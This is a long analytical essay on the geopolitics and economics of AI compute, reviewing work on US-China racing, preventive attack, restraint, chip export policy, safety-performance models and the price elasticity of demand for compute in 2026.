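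Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this. The rival might not know what is at stake, but people who argue for racing assume that it does. The project might remain secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or the rival might believe it could still win, but then the United States can't be confident of winning. Their argument is strong against people who hold both assumptions. It doesn't apply to an ordinary build-out that improves military power gradually, and Katzke and Futerman themselves say that rivals could probably keep pace with that.

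They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Jervis describes a similar situation, the Stag Hunt, where hunters who cooperate catch a stag but any of them may run off after a rabbit. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) treats the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the mental work humans do, as a harder problem than a trust dilemma. In its model, each of two countries chooses whether to speed up by spending less effort on reducing risk. If the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks, both tend to accelerate, even when both would be better off going slowly. Cooperation becomes more stable when the risks look larger than the benefit. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root,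 2026) similarly finds that accumulating dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

More compute doesn't change these incentives by itself. It would reduce the pressure to hurry if it let a state live well even when its rival developed advanced AI first, but it would increase that pressure if it mainly shortened the race.

### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

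In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that fear of preventive attack would promote stability by deterring states from trying to dominate AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state that tried to dominate AI should expect its rivals to covertly spoil its training runs and, if necessary, physically damage its data centres.

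Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr later summarised their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence agencies would struggle to tell how close a rival was, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and a mistake could start a war. A larger build-out strengthens the first objection, because each new site is another target an attacker would have to destroy.

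Mazarr also thinks the nuclear analogy is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to advance faster in some fields than in others, so that no single moment gives one country absolute dominance. If he is right, the motive for a preventive attack is weak.

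His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, combines mutual promises not to attack AI programmes with better intelligence, continued investment and protection against AI-enabled threats. It includes dispersing and hardening data centres and keeping spare capacity, so that a first strike would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, have similar priorities. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to prepare for an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

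Under these proposals, abundance helps because spare compute at many sites makes a preventive attack less rewarding. But the proposals don't remove the security dilemma. Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind. Chinese planners could want the same for China, and from outside, either country's precautionary investment would look much like an attempt to get ahead.

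### How likely is a preventive attack?

The most important sceptical reply is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). They set out the factors that make preventive war more or less likely, applied them to the development of AGI, and considered three scenarios in which pressure to attack early could lead to war. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and thought a state was more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

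The second finding suggests a different likely attacker. Katzke and Futerman worry mainly that a follower will strike the leader's data centres before it is too late, but Burdette and Demelash's comparison points to a leader attacking a rival that is about to catch up. Bas and Coe's model may explain why. A state with a monopoly has a temporary military advantage and knows what it would lose, while a state that fears someone else's monopoly must risk war over a technology that nobody has yet seen working.

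Fearon's recent chapter in the RAND collection supports the judgement that war is unlikely. He argues that AI will probably not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike, or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an attack in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from networks. A nuclear-armed state would therefore remain too dangerous to invade, even for a rival with far better AI. In Powell's formula, this limits the shift in power and keeps the cost of war very high.

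However, leaders may not see it that way. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, notes that a government could attack because it wrongly believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. A later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, prompted a question in the newsletter Import AI. If the danger depends on leaders believing in powerful AI, does explaining the technology to them make war more likely? The same question applies to companies that raise money for data centres by promising that AI will change everything.

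The low estimate is for war, but the case that abundance sharpens rivalry doesn't depend on war being likely. Export controls, technology theft and covert sabotage can all increase while leaders still regard open war as madness. But anyone who claims that a build-out makes great-power war probable has to answer Burdette and Demelash, and can't do so with the formal models alone. Those models show when a rational state would attack, but they don't show that the United States and China are in that position.

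### Can a leader show restraint?

If other states can't trust a rising state's promises, one solution is to find a promise they would believe. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could.

The usual method is a costly signal, an action that a state with bad intentions would lose too much by copying. For example, a president might make a promise in public so that breaking it would damage the country's reputation. Patell and Guest argue that a penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a state that AI has made overwhelmingly powerful, so an aggressive government could make the promise, wait and then break it. They add that the people in charge may also change, or the same people may want different things once they have that much power.

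Patell and Guest consider measures that would make aggression difficult or impossible, which they call foreclosure guarantees. They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave. A rival would still need some way to check that the American military was using only those models. Promises by AI companies wouldn't be enough either, since foreign governments may not believe that the companies are independent of the American government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of American state power.

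They conclude that restraint is very hard to prove to an adversary that is certain the United States will soon have such power alone. It is easier to prove if the adversary doubts that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, that the United States is close to having one, or that Americans would use it aggressively.

The two-year example shows how much such doubts could matter. Suppose the declining state would get 0.2 next year if all three fears came true, and 0.7 otherwise. It would then do better to wait than to attack as long as it put the chance of all three coming true below 40 per cent. If the state thought each fear was 70 per cent likely, given the ones before it, it would put that chance at 34 per cent and wait. If American progress raised the first two figures to 95 per cent, the combined chance would rise to 63 per cent and the state would attack. To keep the peace, the United States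 would have to persuade it that the chance of American aggression was below about 44 per cent.

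## The case that distribution matters more than quantity

In the earlier example of a world with 100 AI chips, the larger state built another 100 and its rival's share fell from 20 per cent to 10. If the rival had built them instead, it would have had 60 per cent. The world has 200 chips in both cases, but a different state has reason to be afraid in each. People who stress distribution therefore consider the total a poor guide to the risk of conflict, from economic coercion up to great-power war. They disagree about which distribution is safest. Some want democracies to hold most of the compute, some want rivals to depend on the same factories, and others want the leader to share the gains.

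### A lead for democracies

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), argues that the United States and its democratic partners should host most of the world's AI data centres. Its stated goal is to shift relative progress towards democracies, not to speed up the overall build-out.

Their argument starts from a host government's power to tax a data centre, inspect it, set rules for it and keep military AI under its own control. They expect authoritarian governments to use AI to watch their citizens and to rely less on workers who might demand rights. They also think such governments are more likely to hide failures, as the Soviet Union did at Chernobyl. They want democracies to have a clear lead, though not a monopoly, because a close race would push democracies to cut corners on safety.

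A financial model of the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries over 12 years estimates what would attract such sites to a country. In the United States, the site is worth roughly $10 billion, and a one-year delay costs its owner $543 million of that. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, and losing the usual state tax breaks costs $338 million. Speed therefore matters more than cheap power or subsidies. A project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States. Germany, where the wait for a grid connection can reach seven years, comes last. The American position is fragile, because one extra year of delay would put the country fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

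China is not among the model's ten countries. The model shows how democracies could win data centres from one another and from the Gulf, but it does not address whether their lead would prevent war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a shortage of chips is holding China back. They expect it to make only 1 to 2 per cent as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, although it generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity. A democratic lead in data centres therefore depends on China remaining short of chips as well as on faster building permits in Europe.

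They also compare hosting compute with belonging to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. Even a country with a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could hurt others by threatening to take its share offline. They offer this as a reason for allies to join the build-out, but it also means that spreading compute across more countries gives more governments a way to coerce others.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, goes further. In October 2024 he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a sequel, he says democracies should not sell the Chinese Communist Party chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so he fears that a leader could pull so far ahead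 that nobody catches up. He also thinks China is several years from producing leading chips in quantity and that the decisive period will probably fall within those years, so chips sold now would arrive when they matter most.

Amodei doesn't trust nuclear weapons to protect a country that falls behind in AI, which is close to the opposite of Fearon's judgement. He thinks powerful AI might find a rival's submarines or disable the satellites that detect missile launches. He also wouldn't be satisfied with a balance of power, because each government could still use AI to repress its own people. He would regard some kinds of peace as a disaster, so his argument is only partly about preventing war.

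Amodei wants limits on democracies, including a ban on using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. Those limits would protect American citizens but wouldn't reassure Beijing. He expects a dominant coalition to "contain" autocracies, and he wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to see the coalition's lead as a threat to their government's survival.

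Critics object to the strategy for different reasons. Howell (2026), in *Pax Silica*, traces the American-led supply-chain alliance of that name to Amodei's 2024 essay. Howell warns that because Washington calls so many countries hostile, it could use control of AI against any government that defies it, including friendly ones such as Spain. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American national security, whatever one's ethics or geopolitical preferences.

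### A rival that needs the same factories

In February 2025 the technology analyst Ben Thompson proposed almost the reverse policy on chips, in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. He would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips, and let Huawei and others have their own designs made at TSMC in Taiwan. He would also close the loopholes in American controls on chipmaking equipment, so that Chinese factories such as SMIC fell further behind and China depended on Taiwan for its best chips.

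Thompson thinks American restrictions since 2018 have produced the worst combination. China has learned to manage without TSMC, while the American AI industry has come to depend on it completely. A war over Taiwan would probably destroy the plants, and he wants China to lose as much by that as the United States would. (Whether such dependence really deters an attack is a separate question.)

Thompson also warns that the restrictions could be dangerous if they work. China has had a reason to leave Taiwan alone for now, because its own military and industrial position improves every year. If the United States were about to develop AI with military uses while China could not get the chips to follow, China would no longer gain by waiting. In that case, he writes, "the prudent course is to move sooner rather than later". The reasoning is the same as for a preventive attack on American data centres,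 except that the target would be Taiwan's factories.

The proposal depends on China trusting a supply that Washington could stop. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, so China would probably keep paying for its own factories while it bought Taiwanese chips. Chinese companies have also become good at working around limits on the chips they can buy. According to ICLE, an American law and economics institute, the AI company DeepSeek got around the slow connections on its legally available chips by setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each one to manage traffic between chips.

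The dependence would also soon stop being mutual. Thompson wants subsidies for American factories, including Intel's, so that the United States needs Taiwan less, and he describes China's reliance on the island as a drawback to accept until then. If the plan succeeded, China would have more to lose from a war than America would, and America might have less reason to defend Taiwan.

Thompson admitted that his proposal would unleash Chinese AI and that he found parts of it dangerous. In a follow-up for Stratechery, he accepted that ending the chip ban might be a mistake and hoped that people who wanted a tighter ban would see that they could be wrong too.

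Neither Amodei nor Thompson would sell chipmaking tools to China. Their disagreement about selling it chips is largely about timing. If decisive AI is a few years away, chips sold today could help China build it first, and its dependence on Taiwan would have little time to develop. If decisive AI is much further off, or never arrives as a single breakthrough, the chips are less dangerous and the dependence is more valuable. Amodei also worries about what the Chinese government would do if it were winning, while Thompson worries about what it would do if it were sure to lose.

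### Paying a follower to leave the race

A leader could also offer its rival something in exchange for giving up. In their draft paper *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) worked out when both sides would keep such a bargain.

In the model, two states can pay for AI research in each period. Research may produce a discovery, and may also cause an accident that harms both states. After some unknown number of discoveries, one state reaches "transformative AI", which benefits it from then on and does lasting harm to the other. Ordinary discoveries are also useful, especially to a state that has them to itself.

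Under the bargain, the follower stops its research, and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes for good. As long as both comply, the leader is certain to finish first, the follower gets a growing stock of technology without doing its own research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

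Whether this bargain holds depends on how far behind the follower is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides keep the bargain when the follower is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the follower prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. At three or more, the leader has too little to fear and won't share. Lower stakes can make agreement harder. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing the race, which is the same for both states, from 4 units a period to 1, no deal was possible at any gap, because the leader had less to lose in a race and would no longer share technology to avoid one. But if ordinary discoveries are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind drops out.

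Payments sometimes work too, but they can fail where sharing technology succeeds. A follower that takes payments and does no research falls further behind each year, until it can no longer race and the leader can stop paying. Expecting this, the follower refuses the deal or breaks it early. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume racing, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal.

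The same reasoning suggests that selling a follower chips would work better than renting it compute. A provider can cut off rented compute, leaving the follower no better able to race than before. If the follower owned the chips, it could resume racing, at least until they became outdated.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first draft, by the United States and the Soviet Union, did little more than ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, including several that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade, and they won a promise of help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries can now make nuclear weapons, and nine have them. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that another scholar doubts the United States meant the treaty as a trade, and that some studies find that states are more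 likely to seek weapons after receiving civilian help. The second finding is a particular problem for compute, because the same chips have both civilian and military uses.

### When cheaper compute makes a race safer

If a government or supplier could set the price of compute, should it make compute cheap for everyone, expensive for everyone, or cheap for one side? Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model to answer this. Each developer buys compute at a price r and divides it between making its system more powerful and making it safer. With y units spent on performance p and x units on safety s:

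- p = B · y^β
- s = A · x^α · p^(−θ)

The parameters A and B measure how productive the spending is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a powerful system is to make safe. If θ is 1, a developer that doubles performance without spending more on safety halves its safety. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so s = 19 means odds of 19 to 1, or a 95 per cent chance.

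The developers then enter a contest. With two of them, the first wins with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂), its share of total performance. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses d. Each developer chooses its spending to maximize its expected payoff, given what the other does.

When the two are identical, a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β. Increasing both kinds of spending by a factor of c multiplies safety by c^(α − θβ), so safety falls when θβ > α. With α = β = 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. Four times as much compute then doubles performance and multiplies safety by 2^(1 − θ), which is 1.41 if θ = 0.5 and 0.5 if θ = 2.

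Developers will also change how they divide their compute. Suppose two developers would each lose as much in a disaster as the prize is worth, and each starts with odds of 19 to 1. Suppose the price of compute then falls by three quarters, and both choose their best spending again.

| θ | Risk of disaster before | Risk after compute becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 8% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
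| 2 | 10% | 12% |

In the last row, both developers increase the share of compute they devote to safety from 43 to 57 per cent, but the risk still rises and both end up worse off than when compute was expensive. Each has an even chance of winning in all three rows, so abundance changes how dangerous the race is without putting either developer ahead.

Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ. They suggest it may be low for products such as self-driving cars, which customers won't buy unless they are safe, and they cite research in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. A government racing to build a secret weapon has no such customers, so commercial evidence may understate the danger of a race between states.

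Their second main result is about favouring one side. If one developer's compute becomes cheap enough while its rival's price stays the same, the risk of disaster falls towards zero. The rival can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can stop chasing performance and spend its compute on safety. But unless θ is low, a small subsidy makes a disaster more likely before a large one makes it less likely. The result also assumes that developers want performance only in order to win. One that wanted the most powerful AI for its own sake would keep pushing. (Jensen and colleagues checked all these results by solving the model for many sets of numbers, not by a general proof.)

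This partly supports the Carnegie paper. A clear lead can relieve the pressure to cut corners, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) similarly found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a weak follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a lead short of a monopoly, and a moderate lead may be the dangerous kind. It is also not enough for the leader to be more careful than its rival. In the compute-pricing model, helping a developer that is only somewhat more cautious often raises the risk, because its rival cuts corners to keep up. Helping a much more cautious developer is reliably better only if no one but the winner can cause a disaster.

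### One frontier for everyone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies companies that race through the last stage of AI development. Slower research gives them more time to learn how to make AI safe, but each company has two reasons to hurry. Arriving first improves its chance of a commercial prize, and the company considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates for everyone.

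Gan measures these pressures by how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. If all companies followed a common rule on research, a reduction of 0.25 per cent a month would be enough, which only compensates them for getting their money later. Three racing companies would each require 8.3 per cent. Ignoring the danger to others adds 0.5 percentage points to the 0.25, and competing for the prize adds the other 7.5. The racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, whereas under the common rule they would take 69 months with a 6 per cent chance. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent as assumptions from a published scenario, so the comparison between the two cases is more informative than either figure.

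Suppose every company publishes its findings immediately. Any discovery then moves all of them forward, so nobody can get ahead and the contest disappears. Each company's research also adds to a single shared danger, which it now has to weigh in full. In Gan's model, the companies then slow down to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to.

Real publication falls short of this because delays give the discoverer a head start and companies keep some research to themselves. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings too. That omission matters most here, because if American companies shared the frontier with each other but not with China, the two countries would still be racing.

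### From accidents to war

Neither the compute-pricing model nor Gan's includes war, and the danger in both is an accident that harms everyone. The lesson that applies most easily to conflict is that a general fall in the price of compute doesn't end the contest. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which models states instead of companies, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory. Cheaper compute leaves that advantage in place unless it also makes a small lead less decisive.

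The result about favouring one side is much less safe to apply to states. In the model, a developer that can no longer compete expects to gain about nothing and has no alternative, but a state might be able to go to war. In Fearon's example of dividing $100, fighting was worth 30 per cent of the prize to each side. A state with the same prospects in war, and none in the race, would rather fight. The lopsided division that makes an accident least likely could therefore make an attack more likely, unless the leader offers its rival more than the rival could win by force.

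Offering to share knowledge might not be enough. The United States has about five times as much AI computing capacity as China, so it could run about five times as many copies even if both had identical models and methods. Sharing would end the race to make discoveries, but the two countries would still argue over chips.

Stafford and Trager's bargain asks even more of the follower, which has to let the leader reach transformative AI first. Their game ends at that point and treats the follower's loss as fixed, so it leaves out how the leader would use its new power. A real follower would consider this before agreeing. If it expected the leader to use AI to undermine its government, as Amodei recommends democracies do to autocracies, a supply of older technology would be poor compensation for leaving the race.

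## Does more supply make compute less worth fighting over?

If the world builds ten times as much compute, there will be ten times as much for a state to capture, but each unit will probably sell for less. Whether the total is worth more or less depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) showed that whether a scarce resource leads to war can also depend on this elasticity.

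### The theory of resource wars

In their model, one country owns a fixed stock of a resource such as oil, and another country buys it. In each period the buyer chooses how much to spend on arms and whether to invade. If it invades, it captures a fraction of the seller's remaining stock, and the war destroys the rest. The more arms the buyer has, the larger the fraction it captures.

Suppose a buyer can capture the whole stock of a resource by spending a fixed amount on arms. It would then no longer have to pay for the resource, so it attacks if its future payments would exceed the cost of the arms. As the stock runs down, the buyer gets less of the resource each year at a higher price. If the price elasticity of demand is below one, the price rises proportionally more than the quantity falls, and the payments keep growing until war is worthwhile. If the elasticity is above one, the payments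 shrink, and a buyer that prefers peace now will prefer it later too.

Acemoglu and colleagues concentrate on demand elasticities below one because oil's seems to be in that range. The studies they cite estimate it at between 0.01 and 0.1 in the short run, and still below one in the long run. When elasticity is below one, scarcity leads to war, provided the invader can capture enough of the stock, and competition between oil companies makes the war start sooner. A company that expects an invasion sells what it can before it loses its wells. That runs the stock down faster and makes an earlier invasion worthwhile, so companies sell even sooner. If nothing limits how fast they can pump, the war starts at once. No company can prevent this by holding back, because its own sales are too small to matter.

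A government that controls sales can sometimes prevent a war by selling more slowly. But it can also cause a war that would not have happened in a free market. The government can't commit to future terms, so the buyer has to stay armed to get good ones. If that costs enough, the buyer would rather invade once than keep paying for arms. American export controls put Washington in a similar position, since it decides which chips China may buy but can't bind a later government.

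These results reverse for compute because its supply is growing rather than running out. If demand is inelastic, each increase in supply lowers the total value of the stock, so there is less reason to invade. Altman's claim depends on demand being inelastic. If demand is elastic, growth raises the stock's total value. In the model, a small stock then leads to permanent peace, while a large enough one leads to war.

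### A tenfold increase in supply

If the elasticity of demand is a constant, ε, the price is proportional to Q^(−1/ε), where Q is the quantity, and the value of the whole stock is proportional to Q^(1−1/ε). Suppose a stock is worth 100 and its quantity grows tenfold. If ε = 0.5, the price falls to a hundredth of its original level, and the stock is worth 10. If ε = 2, the price falls only to about a third, and the stock is worth about 316.

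Suppose two rivals compete for this prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total effort. If effort is measured in the same units as the prize's value, V, a state that puts in x against a rival's y expects to gain V · x/(x + y) − x. It stops adding effort when one more unit would raise its expected winnings by exactly one unit, which happens when V · y/(x + y)² = 1. If the rivals are equal, x = y and each puts in V/4, so their combined effort is worth half the prize.

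| Elasticity | Price after the increase | Value of the stock (100 before) | Effort by each rival (25 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% of the old price | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 25 |
| 2 | 32% | 316 | 79 |

A rise from 25 to 79 means that each rival tries about three times as hard to win. It doesn't make war three times as likely, because the effort need not be military and could include smuggling chips, stealing designs or enforcing an embargo.

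### How compute differs from an oilfield

Seizing compute would give a state a less lasting advantage than seizing an oilfield, because most of the compute that will matter in three years doesn't exist yet. If the world's capacity keeps growing at its current rate, a state that captured a tenth of it and added nothing would own less than 4 per cent a year later, and about 1.5 per cent a year after that. A lasting advantage would require control of the supply of new chips, which depends on fabs, foreign machines and engineers.

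Trained models lose their market position even faster. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks models sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between companies' models. A leading model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks and falls by 96 per cent in its first year. The model works as well as ever, but newer models from other companies take about four fifths of the share it loses. Because the marketplace grew about twelvefold over the same period, the typical leading model still on sale after a year earned only 8 per cent less than at the start. The 8 per cent fall is the better guide to how much value a stolen model would lose for a state that wants to use what AI can do, and the 96 per cent fall is the better guide for a state that wants to be ahead of a rival.

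An invader also has to capture enough to make up for what the war destroys. With a constant elasticity, the formulas in the resource-war model imply that an invader can't gain from war, even if arms cost nothing, unless it captures more than half of the stock at an elasticity of 0.5, or more than a quarter at an elasticity of 2. A fab that stops working without foreign parts and staff would give the invader almost nothing, so no state in this model would invade to take one. But the model leaves out states that attack to deny compute to a rival. In its basic form, only the buyer arms, which is a serious omission if the seller is the United States.

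The market value of compute can also differ greatly from its strategic value. The price reflects what ordinary customers will pay for a little more compute, and most of them want help writing software or running a business. It doesn't reflect what a government would pay to stop a rival from getting a decisive weapon first. A state that can buy compute would save only its purchase cost by capturing it, but a state shut out by export controls would gain the full value of using it. In the model, at an elasticity of 2, the excluded state gains twice as much from capturing the whole stock as a state that can buy at the market price.

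### Jevons and the rebound effect

Better software can also make AI cheaper by doing the same work with fewer chips. That could make chips more valuable, because cheaper AI would be worth using for more things. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons described this happening with coal. James Watt's steam engine did the same work with less coal, but coal consumption rose because cheaper steam power was worth using in many more places. Economists call this increase in use the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it more than cancels the saving.

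The outcome again depends on whether the elasticity is above or below one. Suppose better software cuts the number of chips needed for a task to a tenth, and the price of the task falls in proportion. At an elasticity of 2, people buy a hundred times as much AI work and need ten times as many chips. At 0.5, they buy about three times as much work and need a third as many chips.

Many writers on AI take an elasticity above one for granted. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) treats each tenfold fall in the cost of AI as expanding the market more than tenfold, and *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) assumes elastic demand without measuring it. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives a better reason to expect it. Efficiency gains saved energy when people needed only a finite amount of computing. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before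 answering, can turn extra compute into better answers, so demand for them has no natural limit.

*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which is about using AI to evaluate work, warns against treating the Jevons paradox as a law. Compute is only part of what an organisation pays for a usable result. If a person has to check each answer, and checking costs nine times as much as the compute, halving the price of compute cuts the total cost by only 5 per cent, so demand may hardly change.

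OpenRouter's figures give some support to the idea that demand levels off in some uses but not in others. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of programming work in nine weeks but keeps its share of translation throughout its first year. This is partly because developers take longer to adopt new models for translation. But translation users also appear content with a model that is good enough, while programmers keep moving to the best one.

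### What studies of demand have found

Nobody has produced a good estimate of the elasticity of demand for compute, or for AI as a whole. The closest studies look at what customers pay for tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, and their results conflict.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found short-run elasticities of demand "just above one". They called these estimates preliminary and thought the results left limited scope for the Jevons paradox. The abstract of a later journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, doesn't mention the estimates. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes demand as inelastic overall, although some very cheap models attracted so many new uses that total token use rose.

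Zhang and colleagues estimate a price elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model, but they don't regard this as a clean measurement. A company facing such a low elasticity would earn more by raising its price, so the figure doesn't fit how profitable companies set prices. Expensive models may also have advantages that the data don't capture, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Even an accurate figure would partly measure how readily customers switch between models, rather than how price affects the total amount of AI they want.

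A tenfold increase in supply would cut a prize of 100 to 37 if the elasticity of demand were 0.7, but raise it to 123 if the elasticity were 1.1. We can't tell from the existing studies which elasticity is closer to the true value. They also cover short periods, and demand usually responds more to price once people have had time to find new uses.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 per cent more performance each year. Together, these figures imply that spending is growing by about 68 per cent a year. If falling prices explained all the growth in sales, the price elasticity of demand would be about 2.3.

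But AI also became much more useful over the same period, so buyers would have wanted more compute even if prices had not fallen. If demand would have grown by 68 per cent a year at constant prices, the elasticity is only one. If it would have grown faster, demand is inelastic, and the build-out has made the world's compute worth less in total than it would otherwise have been.

Rising spending therefore doesn't refute Altman. Compute can become more valuable every year because AI keeps improving, even if each new data centre lowers its value a little. The motive for conflict would then grow each year, but by less than if fewer data centres were built.

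### Spending, prices and shortages in 2026

The amount of money at stake in compute was growing in 2026. Zhang and colleagues cite plans by the four largest American cloud companies to invest about $325 billion in 2025, and forecasts of more than $500 billion for 2026. By October 2026, the plans Fortune reported for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta totaled about $740 billion for the year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

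Some spending figures are less reliable. 财富中文网 (2026), Fortune's Chinese edition, reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023. The spending figure came from an index by the data company Silicon Data. According to the trading firm Citadel Securities, this index measures the price and mix of the tokens that customers use. It can therefore rise because customers switch to more expensive models, so it does not show that total spending has doubled.

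Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper also vary. Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold annual fall refers to the cost of the cheapest way to reach a given test score. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the prices of models on OpenRouter for quality, gave more weight to popular models, and found a fall of 71 per cent a year, or about 3.4-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance.

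Roodman and Bye found that the price of an AI capability falls fastest when it is new, by 66 per cent a quarter at first and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competitors catch up. A state that always wants the newest capability keeps paying that premium.

Chips have become more expensive to rent. An older chip normally gets cheaper when a better one comes out, but the rent for Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design, rose 22 per cent in a month to $3.28 an hour in early September, as 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips had gone back to the H100. The newer B200 cost $6.75 an hour at the time. By late November it cost $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

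The two B200 prices may come from different indexes, which can disagree widely. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index based on actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The size of the price increase is therefore uncertain, but there is little sign here that a 2.6-fold rise in the world's capacity had made chips cheap.

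The supply of compute can't increase quickly. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and memory and large electrical transformers remain scarce. A shortage of either can leave the rest of the equipment idle. Shortages also change what is worth controlling, because when memory limits production, the companies that make it and the governments that regulate them have the most bargaining power.

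Supply may be growing faster than raw computing power suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, counting memory and the connections between chips as well as computing power. But in November 2026 it still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

### What a glut would look like

High prices encourage companies to build, and in earlier technology cycles they often built too much. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than internet traffic required. Prices collapsed and several of the companies went bankrupt, but the fibre carried cheap traffic for years afterwards. Someone who expects AI to follow the same course can reply that the shortage of 2026 is temporary and that Altman's abundance is still to come.

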